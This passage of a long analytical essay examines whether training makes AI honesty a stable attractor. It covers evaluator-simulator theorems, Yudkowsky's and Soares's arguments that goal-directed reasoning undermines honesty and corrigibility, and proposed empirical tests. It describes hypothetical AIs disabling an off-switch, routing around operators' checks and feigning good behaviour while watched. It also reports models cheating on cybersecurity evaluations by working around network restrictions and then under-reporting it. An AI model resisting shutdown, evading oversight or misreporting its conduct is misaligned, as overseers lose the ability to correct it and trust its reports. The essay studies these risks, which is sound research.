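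If the evaluator can find out the truth, feedback rewards honesty even in a system that is often wrong. The reporter that thinks sunshine is 70% likely expects a reward of 0.7 for "sunny" and 0.3 for "not sunny", so it does best by saying what it believes. Random mistakes by the evaluator need not change this. If the evaluator misreads one record in ten at random, the expected rewards become 0.66 and 0.34, so the honest answer still has the higher expected reward. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones, which a system can learn to predict and may then have an incentive to exploit.

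They also prove that a sufficiently capable system's honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof requires that the evidence the system sees settles the question, so that the true value has probability 1 under M\*. It uses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must have a nearly correct causal model if it comes close to the best possible reward under every change in circumstances. The theorem holds in almost all environments where the best choice depends on the circumstances and the agent's choice affects only its reward. Friedl and colleagues show that the error in the agent's probability for Y shrinks in proportion to its shortfall in reward. Once that error is below one half, the true value is more probable than any other under the agent's own model, so its best guess is correct. A developer who rewards true answers to such questions then rewards exactly the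 honest ones.

### Where the two policies part

For questions about latent variables, the evaluator has to guess too. Friedl and colleagues add a node, E, for the evaluator's verdict, and the system is rewarded when D matches E. They call a policy that predicts E an evaluation simulator, a broader term for the human simulator, since the evaluator might be another machine.

Suppose the weather reporter's developers use a rule of thumb that warm, dry days are sunny. All the training reports come from places where the rule holds. After training, the system receives reports from a hotter country where smoke often hides the sun on still days in the dry season. The system knows about the smoke from its earlier reading, but the developers don't.

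| | Warm, dry day in training | Warm, dry, still day in the smoky season |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sunshine under the system's own model | 95% | 20% |
| Evaluator's verdict | Sunny | Sunny |
| Direct reporter's answer | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | Sunny | Sunny |

The impossibility theorem generalises this example. The proof compares two goals a system might acquire: giving the most probable answer and giving the evaluator's answer.

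1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are optimal for both goals in every training situation.
2. In at least one situation outside training, the evaluator is mistaken. Any policy that is optimal for matching the evaluator then does badly at giving the most probable answer.
3. A capable agent whose goal is to match the evaluator therefore performs perfectly throughout training and answers dishonestly afterwards.
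4. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it may output any of them, it may output this one.

A companion theorem covers mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system sees, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the evaluator makes even one learnable mistake in training, every agent that is fully optimal by the training reward is dishonest, because an honest answer loses reward there. In the weather example, this would happen if some smoky days were labeled "sunny" in the training data. The result depends on full optimality. Real systems often miss some of the available reward, and one that missed only the reward for copying its evaluator's mistakes could still be honest.

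### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator. It gives no probability, so it is compatible with a training method that produces an honest system 999 times in 1,000.

The last step of the proof follows quickly from how Friedl and colleagues define indifference. If training might output any of the top-scoring agents, and one of them is a simulator, then training might output a simulator. The more substantial part of the proof shows that a top-scoring simulator exists even when the feedback in training is perfect, as long as the evaluator can err elsewhere.

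The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. It omits the condition of indifference, which matters a great deal for the attractor question. Gradient descent can have an inductive bias even when only answers are scored. If that bias reliably favoured direct reporters, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore leaves the simplicity claim open, but anyone who expects feedback on answers to produce honesty has to explain what would make training favour honest systems over others that score equally well. The counterexamples from the Game of Life and the diamond vault are reasons to doubt that simplicity or speed always does so.

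Developers might also use evidence from inside the system to single out honesty. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

Some of their assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The system and its developers share one set of variables, and every question refers to exactly one of them. This excludes the case that worried Christiano and colleagues most, in which the system's concepts don't match human ones. The questions also ask only for the value of a variable. "Did you run the tests?" fits that form, but "Would you have run them if nobody had been checking?" asks what would happen under different conditions, and it isn't clear that the theorems cover it.

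### Noisy rewards and biased rewards

Human evaluators make mistakes, and people disagree about how much this matters for honesty. One version of this disagreement came up in an online discussion about training models to confess their failings.

One commenter objected that the argument about latent knowledge assumes that training builds a policy from scratch. If training worked that way, the commenter argued, language models would be far worse than they are, because the people paid to rate their answers report incomplete instructions and unrealistic time limits. A model that has learned to predict human text can already imitate many personas, including an honest person and a deceitful one. Later training mostly strengthens some of these personas relative to others. If the rewards strengthen the honest persona on the whole, it can remain dominant even though some rewards mistakenly favor other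 personas. If the honest persona is sufficiently more likely at the start, the deceitful one may become so improbable that it effectively never appears.

Another commenter agreed that language models tolerate noise, but argued that evaluator error is a bias, and that models do learn biases from their training data. Because the simulator earns every reward that an honest answer earns, the feedback never favours honesty, and it favours simulation whenever the evaluator is wrong. In the commenter's example, good relationship advice might be rewarded 80% of the time, while an exact imitation of a forum user is rewarded every time, so the model learns to imitate the forum user.

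Random noise in the labels doesn't help the simulator, but a few biased labels can put it ahead of the direct reporter. Suppose a learner weighs the two policies by Bayes' rule, starts with the direct reporter 20 bits ahead (about a million to one), and allows a 1% chance that any given label departs from what a policy predicts. Random slips by the evaluator, which neither policy predicts, leave the odds unchanged however many there are. But if the simulator predicts a mistake, the mistaken label has a probability of 99% under the simulator and 1% under the direct reporter, so the odds move toward the simulator by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Three such mistakes use up nearly the whole lead, and a fourth puts the simulator ahead.

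In this picture, the number of systematic mistakes matters more than their rate. If only one answer in 10,000 contains one, a million training examples still contain about 100, which provide about 660 bits of evidence. Real networks don't learn by Bayes' rule, and the 20 bits are arbitrary, so the figures only illustrate how the two kinds of error behave. Still, they show that the persona argument works only if the honest persona starts with a very large lead or predictable mistakes are very rare.

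Christiano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the margin for error. A learner with an inductive bias towards honesty can tolerate some systematic mistakes, and it can tolerate a higher rate of them if it needs fewer examples. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be safe. They suggested penalising only answers that evaluators are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how the evaluators might be mistaken, and rechecking or discarding the few examples with an unusually large influence on the result. They thought errors in the data were more likely to be fixable than a bias towards the simulator.

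The commenter who raised the problem of bias was unsure which policy has the initial advantage. Developers widely reward good behaviour, and telling the truth about oneself is a special case of it. But a language model spends much of its training predicting what a person would write next, and it rarely, if ever, has to report on its own internal activity. The persona argument, like the argument from simplicity, therefore seems stronger for questions about the outside world than for self-reports.

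Another participant pointed out that the simulator also relies on guesses. Without information about who will check its answer or what they will be able to see, it may predict the wrong verdict, while an honest answer requires no such prediction. Developers could exploit this by varying their checks. That should help while models are poor at predicting their evaluators, but not on questions where every available evaluator would make the same mistake.

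Developers could also plant flaws and reward the model for reporting them, even when an ordinary evaluator would have missed them. This is the same approach as having the vault's operator label her own tampering, and it has the same limitation, because people can plant only flaws they understand. A strategic liar might also recognise the planted cases and be honest only about those.

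## The argument that goal-directed reasoning works against honesty

A system that recognises the flaws its developers planted and is honest only about those is reasoning about how to reach its goals. Some researchers expect any system that reasons well enough about its goals to end up doing something similar, even if it started out honest and its developers trained it not to deceive them. Their argument starts from the abilities that make a system good at hard tasks, and doesn't depend on which policy is shortest or whether evaluators make mistakes.

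### Why Yudkowsky calls corrigibility anti-natural

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". He calls an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down even though they built it imperfectly. A property is anti-natural in this sense if reasoning well about how to reach a goal tends to undo the property unless something preserves it.

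Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring its owner coffee, and there is a 10% chance that she will switch it off on the way. The robot has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves the switch alone, and a 100% chance if it disables the switch first. A robot that picks the plan with the best chance of success will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Yudkowsky's slogan for this is "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and he thinks the same reasoning holds for almost any goal.

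Making the robot value being off as much as delivering coffee would replace this problem with another, because the robot would switch itself off at once. Doing so achieves full value for certain, while setting out for the coffee carries at least a small risk that the robot ends up neither off nor successful. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, looked for a formula that avoids both problems and did not find one.

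In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Soares debated the claim in writing with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic than they are. Soares said that the institute had hoped to show that corrigibility and effective planning conflict only superficially. Instead, the agents it devised tried to persuade people to shut them down, bet at unreasonable odds that nobody would, or were not corrigible at all. These failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't prove that no formula exists.

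*AGI Ruin* compares training for corrigibility with taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to answer 555 to 222 + 222 as a special case. Training might achieve this for the problems it covers. But the system's general method still gives 444, and Yudkowsky expects the system to follow that method on unfamiliar problems.

A behaviour can be "anti-natural" without being hard to understand. When Shah asked whether a very intelligent person could write a plan that corrigibly helped an alien civilisation, both Soares and Yudkowsky said they could but wouldn't want to without some outside reason.

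### From corrigibility to honesty

The robot's calculation also applies to what a system tells its overseers. The coding assistant that wants its code used does worse by admitting a flaw if the reviewer will then reject the program. More generally, an honest answer hinders a system's goal whenever the truth would lead people to act against that goal. A system that is weaker than its overseers and wants to avoid correction may have no option but to deceive them.

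The claim is weaker for honesty than for corrigibility. Being switched off interferes with almost every goal, but telling the truth does so only when somebody would use it against the goal. A coherent formula for an honest agent is also easy to write: choose the best plan among those that contain no lies. Such an agent has no odd incentive to get itself switched off. It is unclear whether training would produce this agent, and how it would treat plans that mislead people without containing a lie.

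The arithmetic analogy can also support the view that honesty is the natural outcome. If someone asks a capable system a factual question, its general machinery produces the true answer, and a lie looks like the special case. Yudkowsky's account of why capabilities outlast alignment suggests a response. He argues that reality corrects a system's false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing comparable corrects goals that matched the reward in training and differ from what the developers wanted. On this account, growing capability keeps a system's beliefs accurate but does not ensure that it reports them honestly, because its goals determine what it says.

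### The argument of *Deep Deceptiveness*

Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that simply training an AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. Two objections were already familiar. Developers may be able to penalise only visible deception and not the thoughts behind it, and a system that they penalise for deceptive thoughts may learn to hide them. Soares accepts both objections but thinks there is a deeper obstacle, which remains even if the system really does stop thinking the thoughts that training targeted. His argument runs roughly as follows:

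1. Deceiving its overseers would sometimes serve the system's goals. This is a fact about the world, so it stays true however the developers train the system to react to the thought of deception.
2. A system that can solve hard, unfamiliar problems is good at finding and using facts that help it. It does so by combining general skills, such as restating a problem in a different form, which are harmless in themselves.
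3. Training against deception teaches the system to avoid the kinds of deceptive thought that came up in training. Training it to avoid combining its skills in new ways would cripple it.
4. As the system improves, some new combination of skills is therefore likely to give it the benefits of deception in a form that the trained aversion doesn't recognise.

He illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that cannot think about evading its operators' checks. The AI treats the delays the checks cause as an ordinary obstacle, restates the obstacle as an abstract puzzle, and finds a solution that avoids the checks.

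Soares calls the story fanciful, but a system that can do hard engineering has to organise its thinking somehow, and he expects any other set of skills to have its own weak point. In an extreme case, the system decides that it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. Leaving its aversion to deception out of the new AI is not a deceptive act, so doing this may not trigger the aversion.

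Soares argues that training may not catch deception while it is still minor, even though gradient descent changes a network in small steps. In his view, a skill can develop gradually on problems that have nothing to do with deception, and produce deception only once it is fully developed.

The risk depends heavily on how reliable the aversion is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each new combination of skills has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a way around the aversion, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 63% after 1,000 combinations and over 99% after 5,000. If the chance per combination is one in a million, the total risk after 5,000 combinations is only about 0.5%. Soares gives reasons to think that the chance per combination is not zero, and most of the replies to him are reasons to think that it could be very small.

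Soares describes two possible ways to avoid this problem. Developers could make it false that deception would serve the system's goals. The system could then think as hard as it liked about whether to deceive its operators and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. Alternatively, developers could understand the system's thinking well enough to keep it from ever concluding that deception is useful. That might mean restricting the subjects it thinks about and having many people review each clever new combination of skills that suddenly makes success look more likely. Soares doesn't think this is impossible, but he thinks it takes far more understanding than penalising deception in training and hoping that works.

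### Deception without a dishonest answer

The AI in the example does not have to state anything false. It never thinks of its plan as a way to avoid the operators' checks, so if they asked whether that was its aim, it might honestly but wrongly say no. One commenter compares this with the economist Robin Hanson's claim that people, who are poor liars, come to believe respectable explanations for what they do.

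A system trained to avoid thoughts of deception could be honest but give useless self-reports, because it would lack the beliefs needed to answer informatively. This may be as bad as lying for an overseer who relies on asking the system about itself.

Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on eliciting latent knowledge, commented on a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness* that he thought most people who want non-deceptive AI would train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just penalise deceptive behaviour. The example looked to him like a system that didn't understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares disagreed. He thought the system could understand its own workings but not care about reporting them, and that shallow training in honest reporting wouldn't keep up with its growing capabilities.

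Soares encouraged others to work out an example of that kind but did not do so himself, so the version of his argument most relevant to self-reports is the least developed. Xu also asked why the AI would get around its aversion by such an elaborate route when a more ordinary one might work, and Soares thought this was a fair question.

### The premise that deception would serve the system's goals

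Shah agreed that ambitious plans require consequentialist reasoning, and that such reasoning is dangerous when it aims at a bad goal. But he complained that when he asked why the goal would be bad, he kept hearing what a capable system would do with a bad goal. He said the argument is circular without a separate reason to expect bad goals.

Soares conceded that if someone could build a powerful planner that only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly, the problem would be mostly solved, but he said that aiming the planner is the hard part. But a good goal would not guarantee honesty, because a system whose only goal was to do what was best for its users might still tell them a comforting lie.

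In a later addition to Shah and Yudkowsky's exchange, Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect bad goals. The first is that training produces goals that happen to agree with the reward in the training environment, but may stop agreeing with it once the system can act in very different circumstances. The second is that if the reward comes from people's ratings, a system that learns exactly what produces the ratings will also learn that it can raise them by manipulating the raters. The second reason resembles the human simulator problem, except that the system changes its evaluators' beliefs as well as predicting them.

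The system could become a strategic liar without starting out as one. Yudkowsky describes a system that begins with dozens of small drives, which together produce good predictions in training. As it becomes more capable, the drives combine into a single goal other than good prediction. It then predicts well only while it expects someone to check.

Shah thought such stories showed what could go wrong, but not that it almost certainly would. He thought a system that already understands human concepts might attach its goals to the right ones. He saw no particular reason to expect honest or obedient behaviour to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous ones, but no overwhelming reason to expect it to fail either. Yudkowsky answered by comparing the problem to rocket design, where the forces are so large relative to the strength of the materials that mistakes rarely lead to pleasant surprises.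 The comparison works only if capable reasoning does push hard against honesty, which is the point in dispute.

Shah also described a goal that makes cooperation useful. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system tries to maximise a goal it doesn't know, and treats what people do as evidence about it. While it is uncertain, it asks people questions and avoids irreversible actions. It would presumably have a reason to keep them well informed, because informed people give better answers. Soares objected that such a system stops accepting corrections once it has learned enough and become powerful. This does no harm if it has learned the right goal, but nobody knows how to ensure that it will. If the system were honest only because it needed information from people, its honesty would fade in the same way.

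Another objection is that deception may serve a goal in principle but still be likely to backfire for a system that isn't good at it. For example, a pupil who is bad at cheating may get better grades by also wanting not to cheat. In a discussion of this case under *Deep Deceptiveness*, one participant suggested that the disagreement is partly about how long early lessons last. Early training might be enough if a system learns a rule against deception while deception doesn't help it, and keeps the rule after becoming good at deceiving. The participant thought Soares would expect the more general reasoning that develops later to override the rule.

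### The premise that problem-solving works against honesty

The AI in Soares's example uses its intelligence only for its task. Its aversion to deception is a reflex that stops certain thoughts but does no planning. A commenter argued that this meant the AI in the example was bound to fail. In the commenter's view, a system that also strongly wanted to be honest, and endorsed that wish on reflection, would use its skills to serve that wish too. It would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, fix those problems before acting, and look for clearer ways to explain itself to its supervisors.

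If such a wish is possible, greater intelligence could help honesty as well as harm it. The commenter did not claim to know how to produce it. The same reward can lead to a wish that a person endorses or to one that she rejects. Most people enjoy ice cream, for example, but some are happy to want it while others see the desire as an urge to control. Another problem is that developers can penalise only the deception they catch, so the system may learn to avoid getting caught.

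Another participant thought that task goals have an advantage over honesty. Training a system to invent a new technology rewards progress towards one concrete result, while training against deception penalises a large and varied set of actions. The participant expected the first to produce a considered goal and the second to produce a collection of reflexes. The system would have to notice that it couldn't think certain thoughts, and investigate why, before it could turn those reflexes into a wish it endorsed. By then it would already be doing what the AI in Soares's example does.

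The first commenter replied that wanting to be honest makes it harder to invent things, just as wanting to invent things makes it harder to be honest. Which desire gives way depends on which is stronger and which came first. But the commenter found it plausible that rewards are more likely than penalties to produce desires that a system endorses. If a system finds the thought of deception aversive, it may avoid checking whether its plans are deceptive, much as people avoid thinking about how their plans could fail. Developers could reduce this problem by rewarding the system for acting with integrity and relying less on punishing deception.

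Timing is also a difficulty. One participant argued that a system can hold a wish that survives further growth only if it is already coherent, capable and able to reflect on itself, the same properties that make a dishonest system dangerous. The reply was that a system that had not yet reached that point would be easier to contain, and that simpler habits of honesty could suffice until then. The first participant doubted that developers could control the order in which these abilities appear.

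It also matters whether the system's wish to be honest concerns only the present. Suppose a woman's quickest walk to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. She dislikes the smell, but she doesn't mind wearing a mask, which prevents the dislike from arising. A commenter used an example like this to argue that a preference that only reacts to the current situation gives its holder no reason to resist its removal. A system that objected to every future deception would reject a plan to switch off its honesty.

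This is a problem for the simple prohibition that Carlsmith described, under which a system refuses to lie now but doesn't try to reduce the number of lies it will tell later. Such a system has no reason to object when further training weakens the prohibition, and the prohibition doesn't stop it from building a second AI that lies. Wanting to prevent future lies would fix both problems, but it would also give the system a reason to resist retraining if its idea of honesty were slightly wrong, and perhaps a reason to tell one lie to prevent five.

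### The premise that a trained aversion is too narrow

Soares assumes that an aversion to deception will be triggered only by familiar forms of it. One commenter asked what would happen if the aversion applied to whole plans, including plans about the aversion itself. The system would then reject "Find something that works as well as deception but doesn't technically count" as a deceptive plan. It would not search for loopholes, so it could find one only by accident.

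The commenter anticipated the objection that accidents become more common as the system gets better at reframing problems and searching for solutions, because the aversion wasn't trained on the reframed problems. But the check might still work on them. Before accepting a plan, the system could translate it back into ordinary terms, look at it from several angles, and ask whether it would deceive anyone. The commenter was unsure, but hoped that sufficiently careful and early training could produce this habit.

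In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares warns that an aversion to deception that also reacted to abstract puzzles might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or plan routes through a network. A check on finished plans should do less damage, because the system could solve the puzzle freely, then consider how the solution would affect people before acting on it. The check would still have to recognise deception in plans too complicated for the developers to have included similar ones in training.

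Another commenter proposed that the system treat deception as an ordinary bad effect of a plan. Whether a plan deceives someone depends on what that person comes to believe. A system that can predict the results of its plans can therefore also predict that an operator will end up with a false belief, and count this against the plan as it would a broken machine. Its ability to recognise deception would then improve along with its general abilities, however it came up with the plan. If that is right, Soares is mistaken to expect the aversion to deception to fall behind the skills it has to control.

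The proposal requires the system to care about the operator's false belief, which returns to the question of goals. The system also has to give that belief enough weight, because ordinary planning can still favor deception when the benefit is large enough. Finally, it needs an accurate concept of deception, which may be hard to learn. Of these three requirements, how much weight to give the false belief seems the least explored. An absolute prohibition on deception avoids the weighing but brings back the problem of loopholes.

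### What honesty in weak systems shows

Soares also concludes that successfully training a weak system not to deceive people is little evidence about what it will do when it has more abstract ways to get the benefits of deception. A weak system may only be able to deceive people in direct ways, and training it to avoid those may be easy. He compares such a system to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians in a line but might drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands.

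*AGI Ruin* makes the same point about alignment in general. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at high levels of capability, and others to return after a first fix. One late problem is that a system deliberately behaves well to fool its developers. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, then about half of the problems of superintelligent systems will first appear after this deception has begun.

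Shah mostly rejected a strong version of this view, but he thought it might explain why Yudkowsky and Soares were so confident of failure. If experiments on systems people can control reveal almost nothing about systems they can't, no amount of early success should reassure anyone. Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach something. When the Dartmouth project of the 1950s failed to produce strong AI over a summer, its researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, though not how to solve it.

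It can be reasonable to learn more from failures than from successes. Suppose a weak system trained for honesty has a 95% chance of passing an honesty test if the anti-natural view is right, and a 99% chance if the attractor view is right. A pass multiplies the odds on the anti-natural view by only 0.96, while a failure multiplies them by 5. But if failures are evidence for a view, passes must be evidence against it, and that evidence accumulates. If each new generation of systems has a 20% chance of a clear failure under the anti-natural view and a 2% chance under the attractor view, then five generations without one reduce the odds on the anti-natural view to a little over a third of what they were.

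This calculation requires a proponent of the view to commit to a rate, and *Deep Deceptiveness* gives none. The calculation also assumes that a pass means the same thing at every level of capability. A very capable liar would recognise the test and pass it, so the anti-natural view predicts passes from strong systems as well as weak ones. Systems in between are the most informative, because they can combine their skills in new ways but can't yet reliably hide the results.

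The length of that intermediate period is disputed. Shah expected AI reasoning to gradually become less shallow, which would leave plenty of time to study such systems. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change, which would leave little time.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had earlier pressed Yudkowsky for predictions. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was precise enough to yield any. Yudkowsky replied that consequentialism is more like probability theory or calculus than like a theory of gravity, and that the question is how closely a real system resembles the abstraction. That question is empirical. If trained systems turn out not to pursue stable goals of their own across different situations, the argument doesn't apply to them, even if it is sound for systems that do.

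If Soares is right about how an aversion to deception fails, existing models trained against deception should deceive more often when a problem comes in an unfamiliar form than in a familiar one, and this gap should persist or grow as models become more capable. If ordinary planning can recognise and avoid deception, the gap should shrink.

In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky expressed some hope for a similar experiment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was trying to train the language model GPT-3 to follow a rule against violence in its outputs. Yudkowsky wanted to see the model in circumstances different enough to reveal what rule it had learned in place of "nonviolence". Researchers could test a model trained to be honest in the same way. If the model stayed honest, the result would be stronger evidence against the anti-natural view had its defenders said beforehand which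 abilities a model needs for their argument to apply.

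## How to test whether a model returns to honesty

Defenders of the attractor view also need to say beforehand what would count for and against it. A model might "return to honesty" by correcting itself halfway through an answer or by recovering over months of further training, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Researchers therefore have to specify the space in which the model moves, the disturbance that takes it away from honesty, and what counts as a return.

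### Space, disturbance and return

The space could be a neural network's weights or its activations. The weights are parameters that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers questions. The activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from its weights and the text, and they change with every word the model reads or writes.

Suppose the coding assistant has failed to solve a problem, and a researcher asks whether it succeeded. She could disturb its activations by beginning its answer with "Yes, all the tests pass" and letting it continue. It returns to honesty if it then corrects that sentence. She could disturb its weights by training it on false reports of success, then train it on ordinary programming tasks and ask again. In this case, it returns to honesty if its reports become honest during the training on ordinary tasks.

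Writing an answer moves the marble in the bowl, but training changes the bowl's shape, so an assistant that always corrects itself within an answer could still lose the habit in further training.

The disturbance has to be strong enough to make the model dishonest. If the model stays honest throughout, the experiment shows that it resists the disturbance but not that it can recover. If the model recovers from a small disturbance, a larger one might still push it out of the basin, so researchers have to increase the disturbance until the model no longer returns to honesty.

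The test also needs to compare honesty with other trained habits, such as being polite or ending answers with a question. If every well-practised habit returns equally fast after the same disturbance, honesty's recovery shows that the original training was thorough, not that honesty is special.

### Six tests

| Test | Supports a basin of honesty | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Return without a reward for honesty | A dishonest model becomes honest during training that never scores honesty | It stays dishonest, or recovers only when developers reward honesty |
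| Many starting points | Models that became dishonest in different ways all recover | Only some kinds recover, such as models that were following an instruction to lie |
| Cost of teaching | Honesty takes fewer training examples than an equally specific form of dishonesty | Both take about the same number, or dishonesty takes fewer |
| Lying pays | Honesty holds as the gain from an undetected lie grows | Honesty declines as the gain grows |
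| Growing capability | More capable models with similar training stay honest and recover at least as well | Honesty or recovery weakens as capability grows |
| Self-report | The results above also hold for a model's statements about itself | They hold only for statements about the outside world |

If honesty is an attractor, a dishonest model should return to it without training or prompts that encourage honesty. Most attempts to make dishonest models honest don't test this, because they provide that encouragement. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, collected a varied set of situations in which models say things they believe to be false, and compared ways of making the models honest. The best techniques involved prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) on general anti-deception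 data.

It is hard to set up a test in which a model could return to honesty without being rewarded for it. Training on programming tasks may reward honesty indirectly, for instance if the raters prefer answers that admit a fault. The simplest solution is to leave the model's reports out of the scoring. If the model then stays dishonest because nothing in its training affects its reports, that counts against the idea that honesty is an attractor.

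Recovery from one kind of dishonesty may not carry over to another. *Did You Lie?* compares four lie detectors on 31 models told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie, whose hidden beliefs the researchers had verified in the models' written reasoning. When models were told to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained liars than on the corresponding base models told to lie. A model that lies on instruction may become honest as soon as the instruction is removed, but that is weak evidence about how a model whose weights have changed would behave. A strategic liar is the hardest model to test for recovery, because it would pass any test it recognised.

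### A fair comparison with dishonesty

To compare how hard it is to teach honesty and dishonesty, researchers need two rules that are equally specific. It is fairer to compare "say what you believe" with "say the opposite of what you believe" than with "lie about your code on Tuesdays". The last rule would probably be harder to teach, but only because it has more conditions. The two training sets should also match in subject, length and style.

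In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) show why the matching matters. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts, reason about each blogger's gender and give a final answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained some models on the correct answers and others on the wrong ones. For a closer match, they also made two copies of the correct answers. In one copy, they changed the final word to the other gender but left the reasoning unchanged.

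Africa and Pfau then tested the models on unrelated questions, including 90 about subjects that the Chinese state censors. All four training sets, whether their answers were true or false, lowered the models' scores for adopting the Communist Party's framing by about 14 percentage points. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, showed the same pattern. If they had trained only on false answers, they might have concluded that false answers make a model more honest.

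A stricter version of the training set used 34 persuasive but wrong answers. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could recover the author's true gender for 74% of them, which suggests that the model often had the right information when it gave the wrong answer. This was the only training set that increased the party's framing, but it did not change results on MASK, the benchmark Ren and colleagues built to measure lying under pressure.

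We would expect these results if training had no pull in either direction. But we would also expect them if the model treated the wrong genders as ordinary errors rather than lies, which is mostly how Africa and Pfau interpret the results. They measured how far a fixed amount of training spreads to other subjects, not whether honesty takes fewer examples to teach than dishonesty. To test that, researchers would have to use answers that the model itself treats as lies and count how many examples it needs before it reliably applies the rule to new questions.

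Developers have already trained released chat models to be honest, so honesty might take fewer examples to teach them than another rule would simply because of that earlier training. A model trained only to predict text would give a fairer comparison, although its training text also contains far more about honesty than about most rules a researcher could invent.

### Incentives, capability and self-report

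If the anti-natural argument is right, honesty fails when a lie would be both useful and safe. To test this, researchers can raise the gain from an undetected lie step by step. An agent with a simple prohibition on lying gives the same answer at every step. An agent that subtracts 10 points for a lie, for example, starts lying once it expects to gain more than 10. If the model never lies, that is evidence for a prohibition, but only up to the largest gain tested. Researchers also need a control with equally high stakes where lying would not help, in case the model is only reacting to the stakes.

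Soares expects honesty in weak systems to reveal little about strong ones, so researchers also have to test whether honesty changes as models become more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cheating. It ran five leading models 475 times each on its cybersecurity tests, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, and AISI thinks cheating depends more on how developers train and align a model than on its capability.

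This is some evidence against the idea that capability alone drives misconduct, but it comes from only five models, which differ in training as well as capability. Testing models of different sizes that were all trained the same way would better separate the effects of capability and training. Cheating is also not the same as dishonesty, since a model could cheat and then admit it.

AISI found that when models were asked about shortcuts they had taken, they both identified what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI could check these answers because it knew what the models had done. It does not think the models are trying to deceive anyone. A model might sincerely believe that its shortcut was allowed.

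Suppose a model claims that it would not have taken a shortcut if nobody had been checking. Researchers can't confirm this from logs, but they can remove the checks, run the model 100 times and count the shortcuts. If it takes 30, its claim was inaccurate, though the model may still have been honest. To test whether honest self-report returns after a disturbance, researchers therefore first have to establish that the model could report accurately beforehand.

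### A test within a single answer

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested for an attractor in the space of activations. They describe honesty as a stable attractor and deception as metastable, meaning that it lasts only until something disturbs it. A marble in a shallow dent on the side of a bowl is metastable, because a small push sends it to the bottom.

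Yuan and colleagues gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. The person can credit the teammate or accept the praise, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. In another, a player in an online match finds a bug that would guarantee victory and a cash prize. Each dilemma had an honest option and a deceptive one, labeled only A and B and shown in random order. Some dilemmas came from DoubleBind, a set made for the study. Others came from an existing set, DailyDilemmas, to which the researchers added increasing losses for honesty.

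The main tests used six open-weight models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. The tests measured each model's choice in two ways. The first, called token-forcing, used the probabilities the model assigned to A and B immediately after the dilemma. In the second, the model first reasoned in writing for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no length limit.

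Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a model trained to reason before answering, also became more honest with reasoning, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues contrast these results with experiments in which people tended to be more honest under time pressure.

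In this setting, the models usually stayed honest even when lying was advantageous, but they moved towards deception when honesty meant giving up more. An agent that weighs honesty against other things would do the same.

### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

The models might become more honest because writing helps them find good arguments for honesty. To test this, Yuan and colleagues cut off reasoning by Gemma 3 27B before it revealed the decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the ending. Half of the samples ended in an honest recommendation and half in a deceptive one. Gemini correctly predicted 97% of the honest endings but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance.

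The reasoning was more informative than that description suggests. At these rates, Gemini would predict deception for about 3 of 100 honest endings and 53 of 100 deceptive ones, so about 95% of its deception predictions would be correct. A rater that guesses "honest" unless it sees clear signs of deception would produce the same pattern.

In a looser version of the test, using the first 1,000 words of reasoning, raters correctly identified 70% of the deceptive endings for Gemma 27B, 73% for Olmo and 81% for Qwen 30B. These figures are probably too high because some excerpts revealed the decision. But the content of the reasoning could still explain a good part of the effect.

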